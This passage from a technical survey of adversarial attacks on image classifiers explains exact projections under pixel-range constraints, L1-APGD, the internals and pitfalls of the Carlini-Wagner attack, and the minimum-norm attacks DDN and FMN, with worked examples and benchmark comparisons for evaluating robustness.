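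Wang and colleagues find λ by bisection. The algorithm starts with an interval that contains the answer, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the answer. It can tell which half to keep because the size of the result never increases as λ rises. In the L2 example, the interval starts as 0 to 1. At λ = 0.5 the result is (0.1, 0.5), with length 0.51, so λ must be larger. At 0.75 the length is about 0.47, so λ must be smaller. Further halving narrows the interval toward 0.633.

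*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein) finds λ for L1 by sorting instead. As λ rises, a coordinate that the pixel range had limited stays at its limit for a while, then shrinks steadily, and finally stays at zero. The total size is therefore piecewise linear in λ, with at most two bends per coordinate. The algorithm sorts the values of λ where the bends occur, moves through them until the total would fall below ε, and solves a linear equation on the last piece.

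In the example, both pixels start at their limits, for a total of 0.6. The second pixel starts to shrink at λ = 0.3 and the first at λ = 0.5. Between those values the total is 0.6 − (λ − 0.3), which equals 0.5 at λ = 0.4. Sorting the bends for d coordinates takes time proportional to d log d, about the same as projecting onto the L1 ball alone. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix doesn't match the paper's proof, which an implementer should follow instead. The pseudocode sorts the bends in decreasing order and swaps the updates for the two types of bend.

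Das Gupta, Kumar and Xiao (2010), in *L1 Projections with Box Constraints*, had already proposed an exact projection algorithm for the L1 case. Its running time grows only linearly with d, even in the worst case. They were working on optimisation with L1 constraints, which researchers use to recover sparse signals, not on adversarial attacks. The formula also extends easily to other limits on single coordinates. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, add a cap on the change in each coordinate by narrowing the clipping intervals.

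### Which coordinates should an L0 attack keep?

Without the pixel range, the L0 projection keeps the k largest proposed changes. With it, a large proposed change may have almost no room. The right measure of a coordinate's usefulness is how much keeping it reduces the squared distance from v. If coordinate i keeps its clipped change cᵢ instead of going to zero, the squared distance falls by

vᵢ² − (vᵢ − cᵢ)².

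Wang and colleagues compute the square root of this quantity for every coordinate, keep the k coordinates with the highest values, and set the rest to zero.

Ranking coordinates by the size of the proposed change can select the wrong ones. Suppose k = 1 and the proposed change is (0.9, 0.5), but the pixel range leaves room for changes of only 0.1 and 0.5. Keeping the first coordinate reduces the squared distance by 0.17 and keeping the second reduces it by 0.25, so the projection is (0, 0.5), even though the first proposed change is larger. Ranking by the clipped size can also be wrong. If the proposed change is (0.9, 0.3) and there is room for 0.2 and 0.5, the clipped changes are 0.2 and 0.3. Keeping the first reduces the squared distance by 0.32 and keeping the second reduces it by only 0.09, so the projection is (0.2, 0).

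On colour images, *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) counts changed pixels instead of changed colour values. It clips all three values of each pixel, then chooses which k pixels' changes to keep. The same procedure can also enforce an L∞ limit by clipping to narrower intervals.

### Rescaling that allows for clipping

Some attacks start with a direction and scale it to a particular length. A noise attack, for example, draws random noise, scales it to the budget ε, adds it to the image and clips the result to the pixel range. Clipping makes the perturbation smaller than ε, which leaves part of the budget unused. Scaling the noise up further compensates for this but also causes more clipping.

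Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, compute the scale η for which the perturbation has norm ε after clipping. Their method works for every p-norm with finite p ≥ 1. When the attack scales the direction v by η, coordinate i changes by η|vᵢ| until it reaches its limit rᵢ, the distance from the original pixel value to the end of the valid range. The p-th power of the norm is then the sum over all coordinates of

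min( |vᵢ|ᵖ · ηᵖ, rᵢᵖ ).

Each term increases linearly with ηᵖ until its coordinate reaches its limit, then stays constant. The algorithm sorts the values of ηᵖ at which coordinates reach their limits, finds the interval in which the sum equals εᵖ, and solves for η.

For example, take a perturbation in the direction (0.6, 0.8) with an L2 budget of 0.5, where the two pixels can change by at most 0.1 and 0.5 before leaving the valid range. We scale the direction by η and clip each pixel at its limit, increasing η until the squared length is 0.25. The first pixel reaches its limit when η² and the squared length are both about 0.028. After that, only the second pixel changes, so the squared length grows by 0.64 per unit of η². It reaches 0.25 at η² = 0.375, or η ≈ 0.612, which gives the perturbation (0.1, 0.490).

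When clipping alone leaves the perturbation larger than ε, this rescaling gives the same point as the exact L2 projection, because the L2 formula clips v/(1 + λ), which is v rescaled by η = 1/(1 + λ). Rauber and Bethge's algorithm can therefore replace bisection in the L2 projection in that case. When clipping alone leaves the perturbation smaller than ε, the rescaling enlarges it to size ε, while the projection leaves it at its smaller size. The two operations also differ under L1, where the projection subtracts instead of multiplying. The rescaling has no solution if the image doesn't have enough room for a perturbation of size ε. For example, positive noise can't change a completely white image.

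Earlier noise attacks by Rauber and colleagues used a binary search to approximate η. The direct method is exact and faster, and gradients can pass through it, so a developer can train a network to generate harmful noise while the rescaling keeps that noise at full strength. Rauber and Bethge describe these uses but don't measure how much the method improves an attack.

All of these methods depend on a norm with a convenient projection. Liang and colleagues point out that most other distance measures have none, so PGD can't use them. They propose a general-purpose optimiser that treats the distance limit and the pixel range as constraints, and needs only a distance that is differentiable almost everywhere. The optimiser satisfies the constraints only to within a chosen tolerance, 0.01 in the runs they plot, so an evaluator has to check the final image. Unlike PGD, it also reports how far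 the solution is from satisfying the conditions for an optimum.

### What ball-then-box does to an L1 attack

The choice of projection matters most for L1. The usual budget is 12, so an update can satisfy the norm bound while changing one pixel by 12, even though the pixel range allows a change of at most 1.

Croce and Hein prove that the result of ball-then-box is never farther from the original image in L1 distance than the exact projection. When the proposal is over budget and the ball projection leaves the pixel range, ball-then-box gives a strictly smaller perturbation in almost every case, for instance whenever the exact projection uses the full budget. They describe this as hiding part of the allowed set from the attack, which is a little strong because ball-then-box doesn't move points already in the set, so every point can still be reached. But an attack's steps often end outside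 the set, and ball-then-box tends to bring them back to the interior, while Croce and Hein expect the highest losses to lie on the outer surface.

The paper's appendix reports a simulation of single attack steps on images with uniformly random pixels, using 100 samples for each number of changed coordinates. After exact projection onto the intersection of the norm ball and the pixel range, the perturbation stayed at the full norm budget. After projection onto the ball followed by clipping to the pixel range, it ended far inside the ball when the step changed fewer than about 50 coordinates. The effect may differ in size on photographs, because their pixels are not uniformly random.

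The same problem affected Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. Its original version creates a perturbation on the surface of the norm ball and then clips the image. Croce and Hein found that this performed poorly under L1. Their version makes each candidate perturbation three times larger and then applies the exact projection.

### How many coordinates should an L1 step change?

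The pixel range also changes the best direction for a step. Without it, the steepest step under an L1 limit puts all of the allowed change into the coordinate with the largest gradient, because changing any other coordinate by the same amount raises the loss less. With the range, that coordinate soon reaches a boundary. Croce and Hein show that the best step then changes the coordinate with the next largest gradient, and so on until the total change reaches the L1 limit.

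Suppose the gradient is (5, −3, 2), the pixel values are (0.9, 0.4, 0.5) and the budget is 0.6. The first pixel rises by 0.1 and reaches 1. The second falls by 0.4 and reaches 0. The third rises by the remaining 0.1. To a first approximation, the loss rises by 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.9. Using the whole budget on the first pixel and then clipping would raise the loss by only 0.5.

If pixel values are uniformly random, each coordinate has room for a change of 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 should cover about 24 coordinates. The exact expected number is 24.67, slightly higher because the last coordinate usually uses only part of its room.

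Changing about 25 of 3,072 coordinates per step would still make slow progress in an attack of 100 steps. SLIDE, an L1 version of PGD that Tramèr and Boneh introduced in 2019, changes a fixed 1% of the coordinates at each step, or about 31. It picks those with the largest gradients and moves each by the same amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, then projects onto the L1 ball and clips to the pixel range. The box calculation partly justifies changing many coordinates at once, but the best number depends on the image and the gradient, so no fixed percentage is best at every step.

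### L1-APGD

Croce and Hein designed L1-APGD to adjust both the number of coordinates and the step size, and to use the exact projection after every step. It works as follows:

1. The first steps change 20% of the coordinates, about 614 on CIFAR-10. The initial step size is ε, so a step has an L1 size equal to the whole budget.
2. After every 4% of the planned steps, the attack counts how many coordinates differ from the original image in the best perturbation so far. It divides this count by 1.5 to get the number of coordinates that later steps will change.
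3. If the new number is at least 95% of the previous one, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. The search has stopped becoming sparser, which suggests that large steps no longer help.
4. If the number has fallen by more than 5%, the attack resets the step size to ε and resumes from the best point found so far.

Early steps thus explore the set by changing hundreds of coordinates, and later steps adjust a few. In the final iterations, the average number of coordinates changed was around 2ε, close to the theoretical prediction, although nothing in the algorithm forces it towards that number.

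A second version also shrinks the ball during the attack. It spends 30% of its steps in a ball of size 3ε, 30% in a ball of size 2ε and the last 40% in the ball of size ε, always within the pixel range. Between phases it projects the result onto the next, smaller set. The best perturbations probably lie in corners and on edges of the allowed set, which a search takes a long time to reach. These points are inside the larger balls, so the early phases can find a promising region more easily. Perturbations from the first two phases may exceed the budget, so the attack uses them only as starting points.

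### How much stronger is the attack?

To isolate the effect of the projection, Croce and Hein ran several attacks with each projection on two CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 images and 100 steps. The exact projection gave a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy in almost all cases. The improvement was slight for SLIDE and another earlier version of L1 PGD and much larger for L1-APGD, so exact projection alone does little for an attack whose steps are poorly chosen.

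They then compared complete attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 models with ε = 12, again with 100 steps and 1,000 images. On 11 of the models, robust accuracy was 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points lower under L1-APGD with shrinking balls than under SLIDE. The table gives the robust accuracy for four of the models and includes SLIDE with ten times as many coordinates per step.

| Model | SLIDE, 1% of coordinates | SLIDE, 10% of coordinates | L1-APGD |
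|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against L1 attacks | 66.6% | 65.7% | 61.3% |
| Trained against L2 attacks | 32.3% | 65.2% | 27.1% |
| Trained against L∞ attacks | 14.2% | 59.4% | 8.0% |
| Known to have gradient masking | 33.3% | 45.4% | 41.4% |

The model trained against L∞ attacks has almost no robustness to L1 perturbations, but a poor choice of one attack setting makes it look nearly 60% robust. In the appendix, Croce and Hein tried five values for this setting, from 0.1% to 10%. The default of 1% worked best on eight of the 12 models, 3% on three and 0.1% on one. Even with the best value for each model, the attack did worse than L1-APGD on every model except the one with gradient masking. On that model, the L1 version of Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced robust accuracy to 20.2%.

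Even with a larger computing budget of ten random restarts of 100 steps, SLIDE left robust accuracy 3.2 to 10.4 points higher than L1-APGD did with the same number of steps, again on 11 of the 12 models. Half of the L1-APGD runs used a second loss function, so this comparison is less controlled. L1-APGD's advantage over the strongest rival, the Brendel-Bethge attack, was much smaller. With many restarts, the two were within about two points of each other on those 11 models. They differed mainly in speed. On 1,000 ImageNet images, 100 steps took L1-APGD 254 seconds and the Brendel-Bethge attack 3,612 seconds.

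L1-APGD also outperformed SLIDE on the four most robust models with a budget of 16, and on two CIFAR-100 models and two ImageNet models. The advantage was sometimes small. On one ImageNet model with ε = 60, robust accuracy was 43.6% under L1-APGD and 44.7% under SLIDE.

The choice of attack had a larger effect in adversarial training. When Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 model on examples from ten-step SLIDE, it at first became robust to both SLIDE and L1-APGD. After about 4,000 training iterations, its robust accuracy under 100-step L1-APGD fell to nearly zero, though it still resisted SLIDE. Changing 5% of the coordinates per step in SLIDE prevented the collapse but left robust accuracy at around 50%. A model trained with ten-step L1-APGD had about 60% robust accuracy against all the attacks they tried, almost 8 points more than the next best model. They suspect, but haven't confirmed,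 that SLIDE's examples all change a similar number of coordinates, so the model learns to resist only perturbations of that type.

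## How does the Carlini-Wagner attack keep its images valid, and does it project?

The standard Carlini-Wagner attack is iterative, like PGD, but it does not project onto a norm ball. Instead, it adds a penalty for the size of the perturbation to the function it minimises. The only bound it enforces is the valid pixel range, using a change of variables that can produce only valid images. Kim (2020), in *Torchattacks*, lists a maximum perturbation ε among the settings of PGD, but not among those of the Carlini-Wagner attack. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) adopts the change of variables "to avoid the projection step", but the only projection that the change of variables can replace is clipping to the pixel range.

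### The penalty and the margin loss

Carlini and Wagner start from the same problem as Szegedy and colleagues, and also turn the demand for a chosen class t into a penalty. Their penalty uses a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the model answers t. For the L2 attack, they minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with x + δ inside the pixel box.

The L-BFGS attack put c on the distance instead and used cross-entropy as the loss. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f and chose one based on the logits:

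f(x′) = max( highest logit of any other class − logit of class t, 0 ).

This is the margin loss. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the third class as the target, f is 2 − 0 = 2. If the attack changes the logits to 1.6, 1 and 1.5, f falls to 0.1, and it reaches zero once the third class has the largest logit. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out that the optimiser then minimises only the distance. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so it keeps rewarding extra confidence in the target class after the attack has succeeded.

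The attack needs the model's logits, not its probabilities. The instructions for the released code, *nn robust attacks* (Carlini, 2016), call for a model without its softmax layer. The L0 attack in that collection, *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), stops with an error if the model's outputs all lie between 0 and 1 and add to 1.

### What the constant c does

A one-dimensional example shows why c matters. Suppose the target class starts 4 logits behind and each unit of perturbation closes the gap by 2, so the smallest successful perturbation is δ = 2. The attack minimises

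δ² + c · max(4 − 2δ, 0).

While the target class has a lower score than the current class, the derivative is 2δ − 2c, which is zero at δ = c. With c = 1, the optimiser stops at δ = 1 and the attack fails, even though an adversarial example exists. With c = 2, it stops at δ = 2, where the two scores are equal. Any larger c also puts the minimum at δ = 2.

On a real network, a large c leads gradient descent to a needlessly large perturbation. The first steps reduce f as fast as possible, regardless of distance, and later steps don't fully correct for this. When Carlini and Wagner varied c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded below 0.1 and always succeeded above 1, where larger values of c produced larger perturbations.

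Carlini and Wagner therefore use a modified form of bisection to find the smallest c that works. *l2 attack*, an adapted copy of the released code, starts the search with bounds of 0 and 10 billion on c. In 70% of cases, the smallest working c gave a distance within 5% of the best achieved with any c, and in 98% of cases the distance was within 30% of the best.

Searching for c takes many gradient steps. In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per image, whereas a PGD run typically takes between 20 and 100. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues note in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) that fixing c makes the attack faster. Fixing c also brings back the failure at c = 1 in the example above. By default, Torchattacks sets c to 1 and takes 50 steps, and its code includes a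 warning that this c doesn't easily produce adversarial images. An evaluator who ignores the warning could easily conclude that a model is robust when the attack was too weak.

### Confidence, optimiser and starting points

The full margin loss also has a confidence setting, κ. It replaces the zero in the formula with −κ, so the loss keeps falling until the target class leads by κ logits. In the one-dimensional example, κ = 2 moves the solution from δ = 2 to δ = 3.

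The larger perturbation helps an attacker who also wants to fool a second model. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of adversarial examples that also fooled the other rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. To measure the smallest perturbation, κ should be 0, which is the value they used in their main results. With κ = 0, the best solution can leave two classes exactly tied. The released L0 code avoids this by adding 0.01 to the gap, so the target class has to be slightly ahead.

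Carlini and Wagner compared plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, an optimiser that combines momentum with a separate step size for each coordinate. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam was much faster. In 92% of cases, it came within 95% of the optimum in its first 1,000 steps.

Gradient descent can also get stuck in a poor local minimum, so the L2 attack runs from several random starting points. It draws them uniformly from a ball centered on the original image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. The attack uses a norm ball only to choose these starting points, and the search can leave the ball afterward.

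### Three ways to enforce the pixel box

None of these three optimisers can enforce limits on pixel values by itself, unlike the L-BFGS-B method that Szegedy and colleagues used. Carlini and Wagner therefore compared three ways to enforce the limits.

The first method takes an ordinary step and then clips every pixel to the valid range. Carlini and Wagner call this "projected gradient descent", which has probably added to the confusion, because the projection here is onto the pixel box only. Clipping changes the image but not the momentum that the optimiser has built up from past steps. Suppose the optimiser has long been pushing a pixel against its upper limit of 1, and its momentum is 0.9 times the old momentum plus 0.1 times the new gradient step. If the gradient then reverses at the same strength, the momentum still points upwards for six more steps, so the pixel stays at 1 and starts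 to fall only on the seventh. Auto-PGD largely avoids this problem because it computes momentum from the positions after projection, so a move that the projection cancelled adds nothing to the momentum.

The second remedy leaves the variables unlimited and puts the clip inside the loss, replacing f(x + δ) with f(clip(x + δ)). The optimiser's memory now matches its variables, but the loss has flat regions. If the variable for a pixel has climbed to 1.3, the model receives 1. It would also receive 1 if the variable were 1.2 or 1.4, so the gradient of f for that pixel is zero, even if the attack would do better with the pixel at 0.8. A distance term computed on the unclipped δ would still pull the variable back towards the original value, but if that term also uses the clipped image, the variable's whole gradient is zero and the pixel stays stuck at 1.

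The third remedy, and the one in the standard attack, introduces a new variable w for each pixel and sets

x′ = ½ · (tanh(w) + 1).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so x′ always lies between 0 and 1. The attack optimises w without limits and computes the perturbation as δ = x′ − x. Carlini and Wagner describe this as a smoothed version of the clip inside the loss that prevents the optimiser from getting stuck.

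### How the tanh slows down black and white pixels

The danger is smaller but has not gone. The derivative of tanh(w) is 1 − tanh²(w), so the pixel value changes with w at a rate of ½ · (1 − tanh²(w)). Since tanh(w) = 2x′ − 1, this equals

½ · (1 − (2x′ − 1)²) = 2x′(1 − x′).

| Pixel value | Slope |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.0198 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0 |

In plain gradient descent, the slope multiplies the gradient that reaches w, then multiplies the change in w when the attack converts it back into a pixel value. For the same gradient at the image, a pixel at 0.99 moves about 640 times more slowly than a mid-grey one. Adam rescales each coordinate's step, which cancels one of the two slope factors, so the pixel at 0.99 moves about 25 times more slowly.

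The problem is worse for a pixel that is exactly black or white, because no finite w gives 0 or 1. The released L0 code therefore moves every pixel very slightly towards mid-grey before it computes w. A white pixel then starts at w ≈ 7.6, where the slope is about 0.0000005. At the code's learning rate of 0.01, Adam changes w by at most about 0.01 per step, so the pixel needs at least 530 steps to darken to 0.99. The code runs up to 1,000 steps for each value of c.

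With enough steps, the attack can overcome this. Carlini and Wagner started from completely black and completely white images and found perturbations that made an MNIST model read them as each of the ten digits. (Two needed no change, because the model already read the black image as a 1 and the white one as an 8.)

Torchattacks omits the small shift towards grey, so pure black pixels start at w = −∞ and pure white pixels at w = +∞. The slope there is exactly zero, so these pixels never move. This freezes most of the pixels in MNIST images, which are mostly black background. For the other pixels, the default of 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 lets w change by only about 0.5. A mid-grey pixel can therefore rise to about 0.73, while a pixel at 0.99 can fall only to about 0.97.

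### Which choice mattered most?

Carlini and Wagner tested every combination of the seven losses and the three box methods on 1,000 instances. They report MNIST results and say that the losses ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10. The margin loss on logits succeeded every time with all three methods, and the next table gives its mean L2 distortion for each.

| Target class | tanh | Clip inside the loss | Clip after each step |
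|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest to reach | 1.94 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| Chosen at random | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Hardest to reach | 6.03 | 7.50 | 5.89 |

Clipping inside the loss did worst in every row, as expected given the flat regions. Clipping after each step did about as well as tanh, and slightly better for random and hard targets, despite its effect on momentum. Tanh is therefore useful more for convenience than for smaller perturbations, because it works with any optimiser and can't produce an invalid image.

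(These figures may be squared distances. For the finished L2 attack on MNIST, the same paper gives means of 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60, and the tanh column is close to their squares. If so, the gaps between the methods are about half as large in terms of length.)

The choice of loss made more difference. With tanh and random targets, the mean distortion was 4.35 for cross-entropy and 3.47 for the margin loss. Computing the margin from probabilities instead of logits cut the success rate from 100% to 44%. The mean distortion for that loss, 3.22, is lower than 3.47 only because it excludes the images on which the attack failed. Cross-entropy always succeeded, while three losses based on probabilities failed on 26% to 56% of random targets, depending on the box method. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless call cross-entropy the worst of the seven losses.

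Carlini and Wagner explain the poor results of some losses by the constant c, which balances the loss against the distance. Along a straight line from the original image to an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so one value of c can work for the whole line. The target's probability stays near zero for most of the line and then rises steeply. For one of the poor losses, the average gradient was about a millionth near the original image and about a half at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is then far too large near the adversarial example, and the attack overshoots.

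### The L∞ attack

Directly minimising c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞ works badly for an L∞ attack because the L∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for every other coordinate. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the penalty reduces only the first change, while the f term may increase the second. After a step, the first change may be 0.49 and the second 0.50, and the search goes back and forth between the two.

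Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change that exceeds a threshold τ:

c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

The threshold τ starts at 1. If the attack finds a solution in which every change is below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and starts again from that solution. It stops when some change stays above τ. Reducing τ from 1 to 0.013, the average Carlini and Wagner report for random targets on CIFAR-10, takes about 40 rounds. Their printed formula has δᵢ without the absolute value, which would leave large negative changes unpenalised. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) gives the version with |δᵢ|.

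Unlike a norm bound, the threshold τ only penalizes larger changes, so a change can exceed τ if the improvement in f outweighs the penalty. The attack therefore has to check afterwards whether any change exceeded τ.

The Carlini-Wagner attack's added complexity brings a modest gain. Carlini and Wagner compared it with Kurakin's clipping attack, which they ran at many values of ε, keeping the smallest that worked. With random targets, the clipping attack needed perturbations of 0.014 on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 on MNIST, compared with 0.013 and 0.16 for the new attack. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, the clipping attack did better, with 0.0078 against 0.0092, which contradicts the paper's claim that its attacks always found closer examples.

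The attack did worse in later tests by Cinà and colleagues, which allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model and searched over ε for the fixed-budget attacks. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack was among the five worst tested. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, it fooled the models on 86.2% of images, while Auto-PGD reached 100%. Measured over the whole curve of accuracy against ε, it did no better than the one-step sign attack. The limit on passes put it at a disadvantage, since most implementations use 10,000 steps for each of several values of c, but the results suggest that it is a poor choice for an evaluator with limited computing time.

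Some software uses the Carlini-Wagner name for an attack that does enforce an L∞ bound. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a "Carlini & Wagner L∞ attack" that takes ε as a setting and uses a change of variables to keep every change within it, and notes that the original gives no such guarantee. This works because a tanh can map w to any interval, including the one from max(0, x − ε) to min(1, x + ε). The method doesn't carry over to L2 or L1 balls, where how far one coordinate can move depends on the others. Another drawback is that the slope of the tanh falls to zero at the edge of the L∞ ball, where strong perturbations tend to put most pixels.

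### The L0 attack

Counting changed pixels gives no useful gradient, so the L0 attack uses the L2 attack as a tool. It works by elimination:

1. Run the L2 attack with every pixel free to change.
2. For each pixel, multiply the size of its change by the size of the gradient there. A small product means that the pixel contributed little.
3. Freeze the least useful pixel at its original value.
4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution.
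5. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, then return the last success.

For each run, the attack starts with a very small c and doubles it until the run succeeds or c exceeds a fixed maximum. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change, without using the gradient, is simpler, but it altered 1.5 times as many pixels.

The paper describes freezing one pixel per round, but the released code freezes several when many are still changing. When all 784 pixels of an MNIST image are changing, the code freezes up to nine per round, and this drops to one once eleven or fewer are changing. A mask copies the original value into every frozen pixel, while the free pixels go through the tanh, so frozen pixels keep their exact original values, even if they are black or white.

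This procedure determines how many pixels to change as it runs, whereas the L0 projection keeps the k largest changes for a k set in advance. It isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible number, because it never unfreezes a pixel. With random targets, it changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10. The earlier Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which starts with no changed pixels and adds them in pairs, averaged at least 45 on MNIST and 58 on CIFAR-10.

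### Comparing the results at a fixed ε

Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful if the model outputs the target class, however large the perturbation. Their 100% success rates are therefore not comparable with PGD's success rate at a given ε. On CIFAR-10, their L2 attack succeeded on every image even for the hardest target class, but the mean distance was 0.51, so at least some of those successes would count as failures under the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

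An evaluator can compare the two by counting only the successes whose distance is at most ε. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning* does this for the L∞ attack and plots the share of successes against ε. The paper used only 100 test images because the attack was slow, with 8 values of c and 30 of τ to try on MNIST.

The distance must use the same norm as the budget. An L2 attack doesn't minimize the largest change to any single pixel, so its success rate under an L∞ budget is a poor measure of L∞ robustness.

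Projecting an oversized perturbation onto the ball afterwards usually fails too. With κ = 0, the attack aims for a point that has only just crossed into the target class, and shrinking the perturbation usually moves it back out. In the one-dimensional example, cutting δ from 2 to a budget of 1.5 leaves the target class's logit 1 below the leading class's. A fixed-budget attack has to enforce the bound during the search so that it can look for the best point inside the ball.

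### PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss

Many papers do exactly that and still call the result "CW". They run PGD with its usual steps and projection, but replace cross-entropy with the margin loss:

loss = highest logit of any wrong class − logit of the correct class.

*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) uses a clear label for this combination, "PGDCW". *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) has a paragraph headed "Carlini and Wagner attack (CW)" that gives only the loss and omits the distance term, the constant c and the change of variables.

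| | Carlini-Wagner L2 attack | PGD with the margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for | the smallest perturbation that works | the highest loss within ε |
| Size of the perturbation | penalty, balanced by c | projection onto the norm ball |
| Pixel range | tanh | clipping |
| Usual steps | Adam | sign of the gradient, under L∞ |
| Margin loss | stops falling at −κ | has no cap |
| Result | a distance for each image | success or failure at ε |

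Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss is useful in itself. The gradient of cross-entropy adds up one term for each wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the weights are 0.24 and 0.09. When the model is very confident, all the weights are tiny. PGD's sign step makes up for a small gradient, but floating-point arithmetic can round the gradient to zero, and then PGD can't move. Defensive distillation, an early defence, produced gradients like this. The margin loss gives the closest rival class a weight of 1 however confident the model is.

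The original Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD with the margin loss can give quite different results for the same model, so a table entry that reads only "CW" is ambiguous. Readers can usually tell which attack was used from the listed settings. A budget ε and a step size indicate PGD, while c, κ and a learning rate indicate the original attack.

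## How do later attacks use projection to find the smallest perturbation?

The Carlini-Wagner attack is slow because it has to search for the constant c, which weighs the classification loss against the size of the perturbation. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), Rony, Hafemann and colleagues ran it with nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each. Even with early stopping, the attack computed about 54,000 gradients on MNIST and took over 35 hours on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A fixed c can't replace the search because the best value varies too much. On MNIST it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ between images, a factor of about 65,000, and adversarially trained models often needed larger values.

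The attack uses a penalty because there is no simple way to project onto the set of images that a model misclassifies. Projecting onto a norm ball is easy but requires a radius, and the purpose of a minimum-norm attack is to find the smallest radius that works. Later attacks therefore project onto a norm ball and adjust its radius during the search.

### Decoupled direction and norm

Rony and colleagues' attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), works for L2. It starts at the original image with a radius ε of 1 and repeats four operations:

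1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, rescale it to length α and add it to the perturbation.
2. Multiply ε by 0.95 if the image before this step fooled the model, or by 1.05 if it didn't.
3. Rescale the new perturbation to length ε.
4. Clip the image to the pixel range.

At the end, the attack returns the smallest perturbation that worked.

Suppose the perturbation (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5, fools the model. A step of 0.1 along the second coordinate gives (0.3, 0.5), with length 0.583. Because the original perturbation fooled the model, the attack reduces the radius from 0.5 to 0.475, and rescaling to that length gives about (0.244, 0.407). The gradient step therefore affects only the perturbation's direction, turning it towards the second coordinate, because the radius determines the length.

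To see how the radius behaves, suppose the direction stays fixed and the model makes an error whenever the perturbation is longer than 0.92.

| Step | Radius | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.998 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.948 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.900 | right |
| 5 | 0.945 | wrong |
| 6 | 0.898 | right |
| 7 | 0.943 | wrong |

A decrease followed by an increase multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975. The successful radii therefore shrink by 0.25% every two steps and reach 0.922 at step 25. In a real attack the direction also changes, which can bring the boundary closer.

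The third operation projects onto a sphere, not a ball, so it lengthens perturbations that are too short as well as shortening those that are too long. Cross-entropy causes less trouble here than when it is used in a penalty, because the attack uses only the gradient's direction and adjusts the radius according to the model's answer, not the loss. The 5% change is based on the smallest perturbation an ordinary image file can hold, which is one grey level in one colour value. Starting from 1, a hundred decreases of 5% reduce the radius to about 0.006, which is roughly small enough to find that perturbation.

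Rony and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, counting any wrong answer as a success. The table gives the mean L2 size of the successful perturbations.

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean L2 size | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, full search | 100% | 1.396 | 54,007 |
| | Carlini-Wagner, fixed c | 99.4% | 1.592 | 100 |
| | DDN | 100% | 1.456 | 100 |
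| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, full search | 100% | 0.154 | 36,009 |
| | Carlini-Wagner, fixed c | 99.8% | 0.173 | 91 |
| | DDN | 100% | 0.150 | 100 |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner, full search | 100% | 0.469 | 21,309 |
| | Carlini-Wagner, fixed c | 100% | 0.986 | 48 |
| | DDN | 99.6% | 0.383 | 100 |

On MNIST, the full search still found slightly smaller perturbations than DDN did with 1,000 steps (1.424). When both attacks had 100 steps, DDN found smaller perturbations on all three datasets, even though Rony and colleagues had tuned the Carlini-Wagner settings for each dataset and left DDN's fixed. The gap was widest for the hardest target class. On MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner attack with a fixed c reached that class on only 31.7% of images, while DDN reached it on every image.

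### The fast minimum-norm attack

DDN's rescaling doesn't work for every norm. Under L0, it doesn't change a perturbation's size, because the number of changed coordinates stays the same. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) therefore project onto a ball, which leaves perturbations already inside the ball unchanged. Their fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) works for L0, L1, L2 and L∞.

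FMN also chooses its first radius differently. Let L be the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so that L is negative when the model makes an error, and let g be its gradient. Until the attack finds its first adversarial example, it sets

ε = ‖δ‖ + L/‖g‖*.

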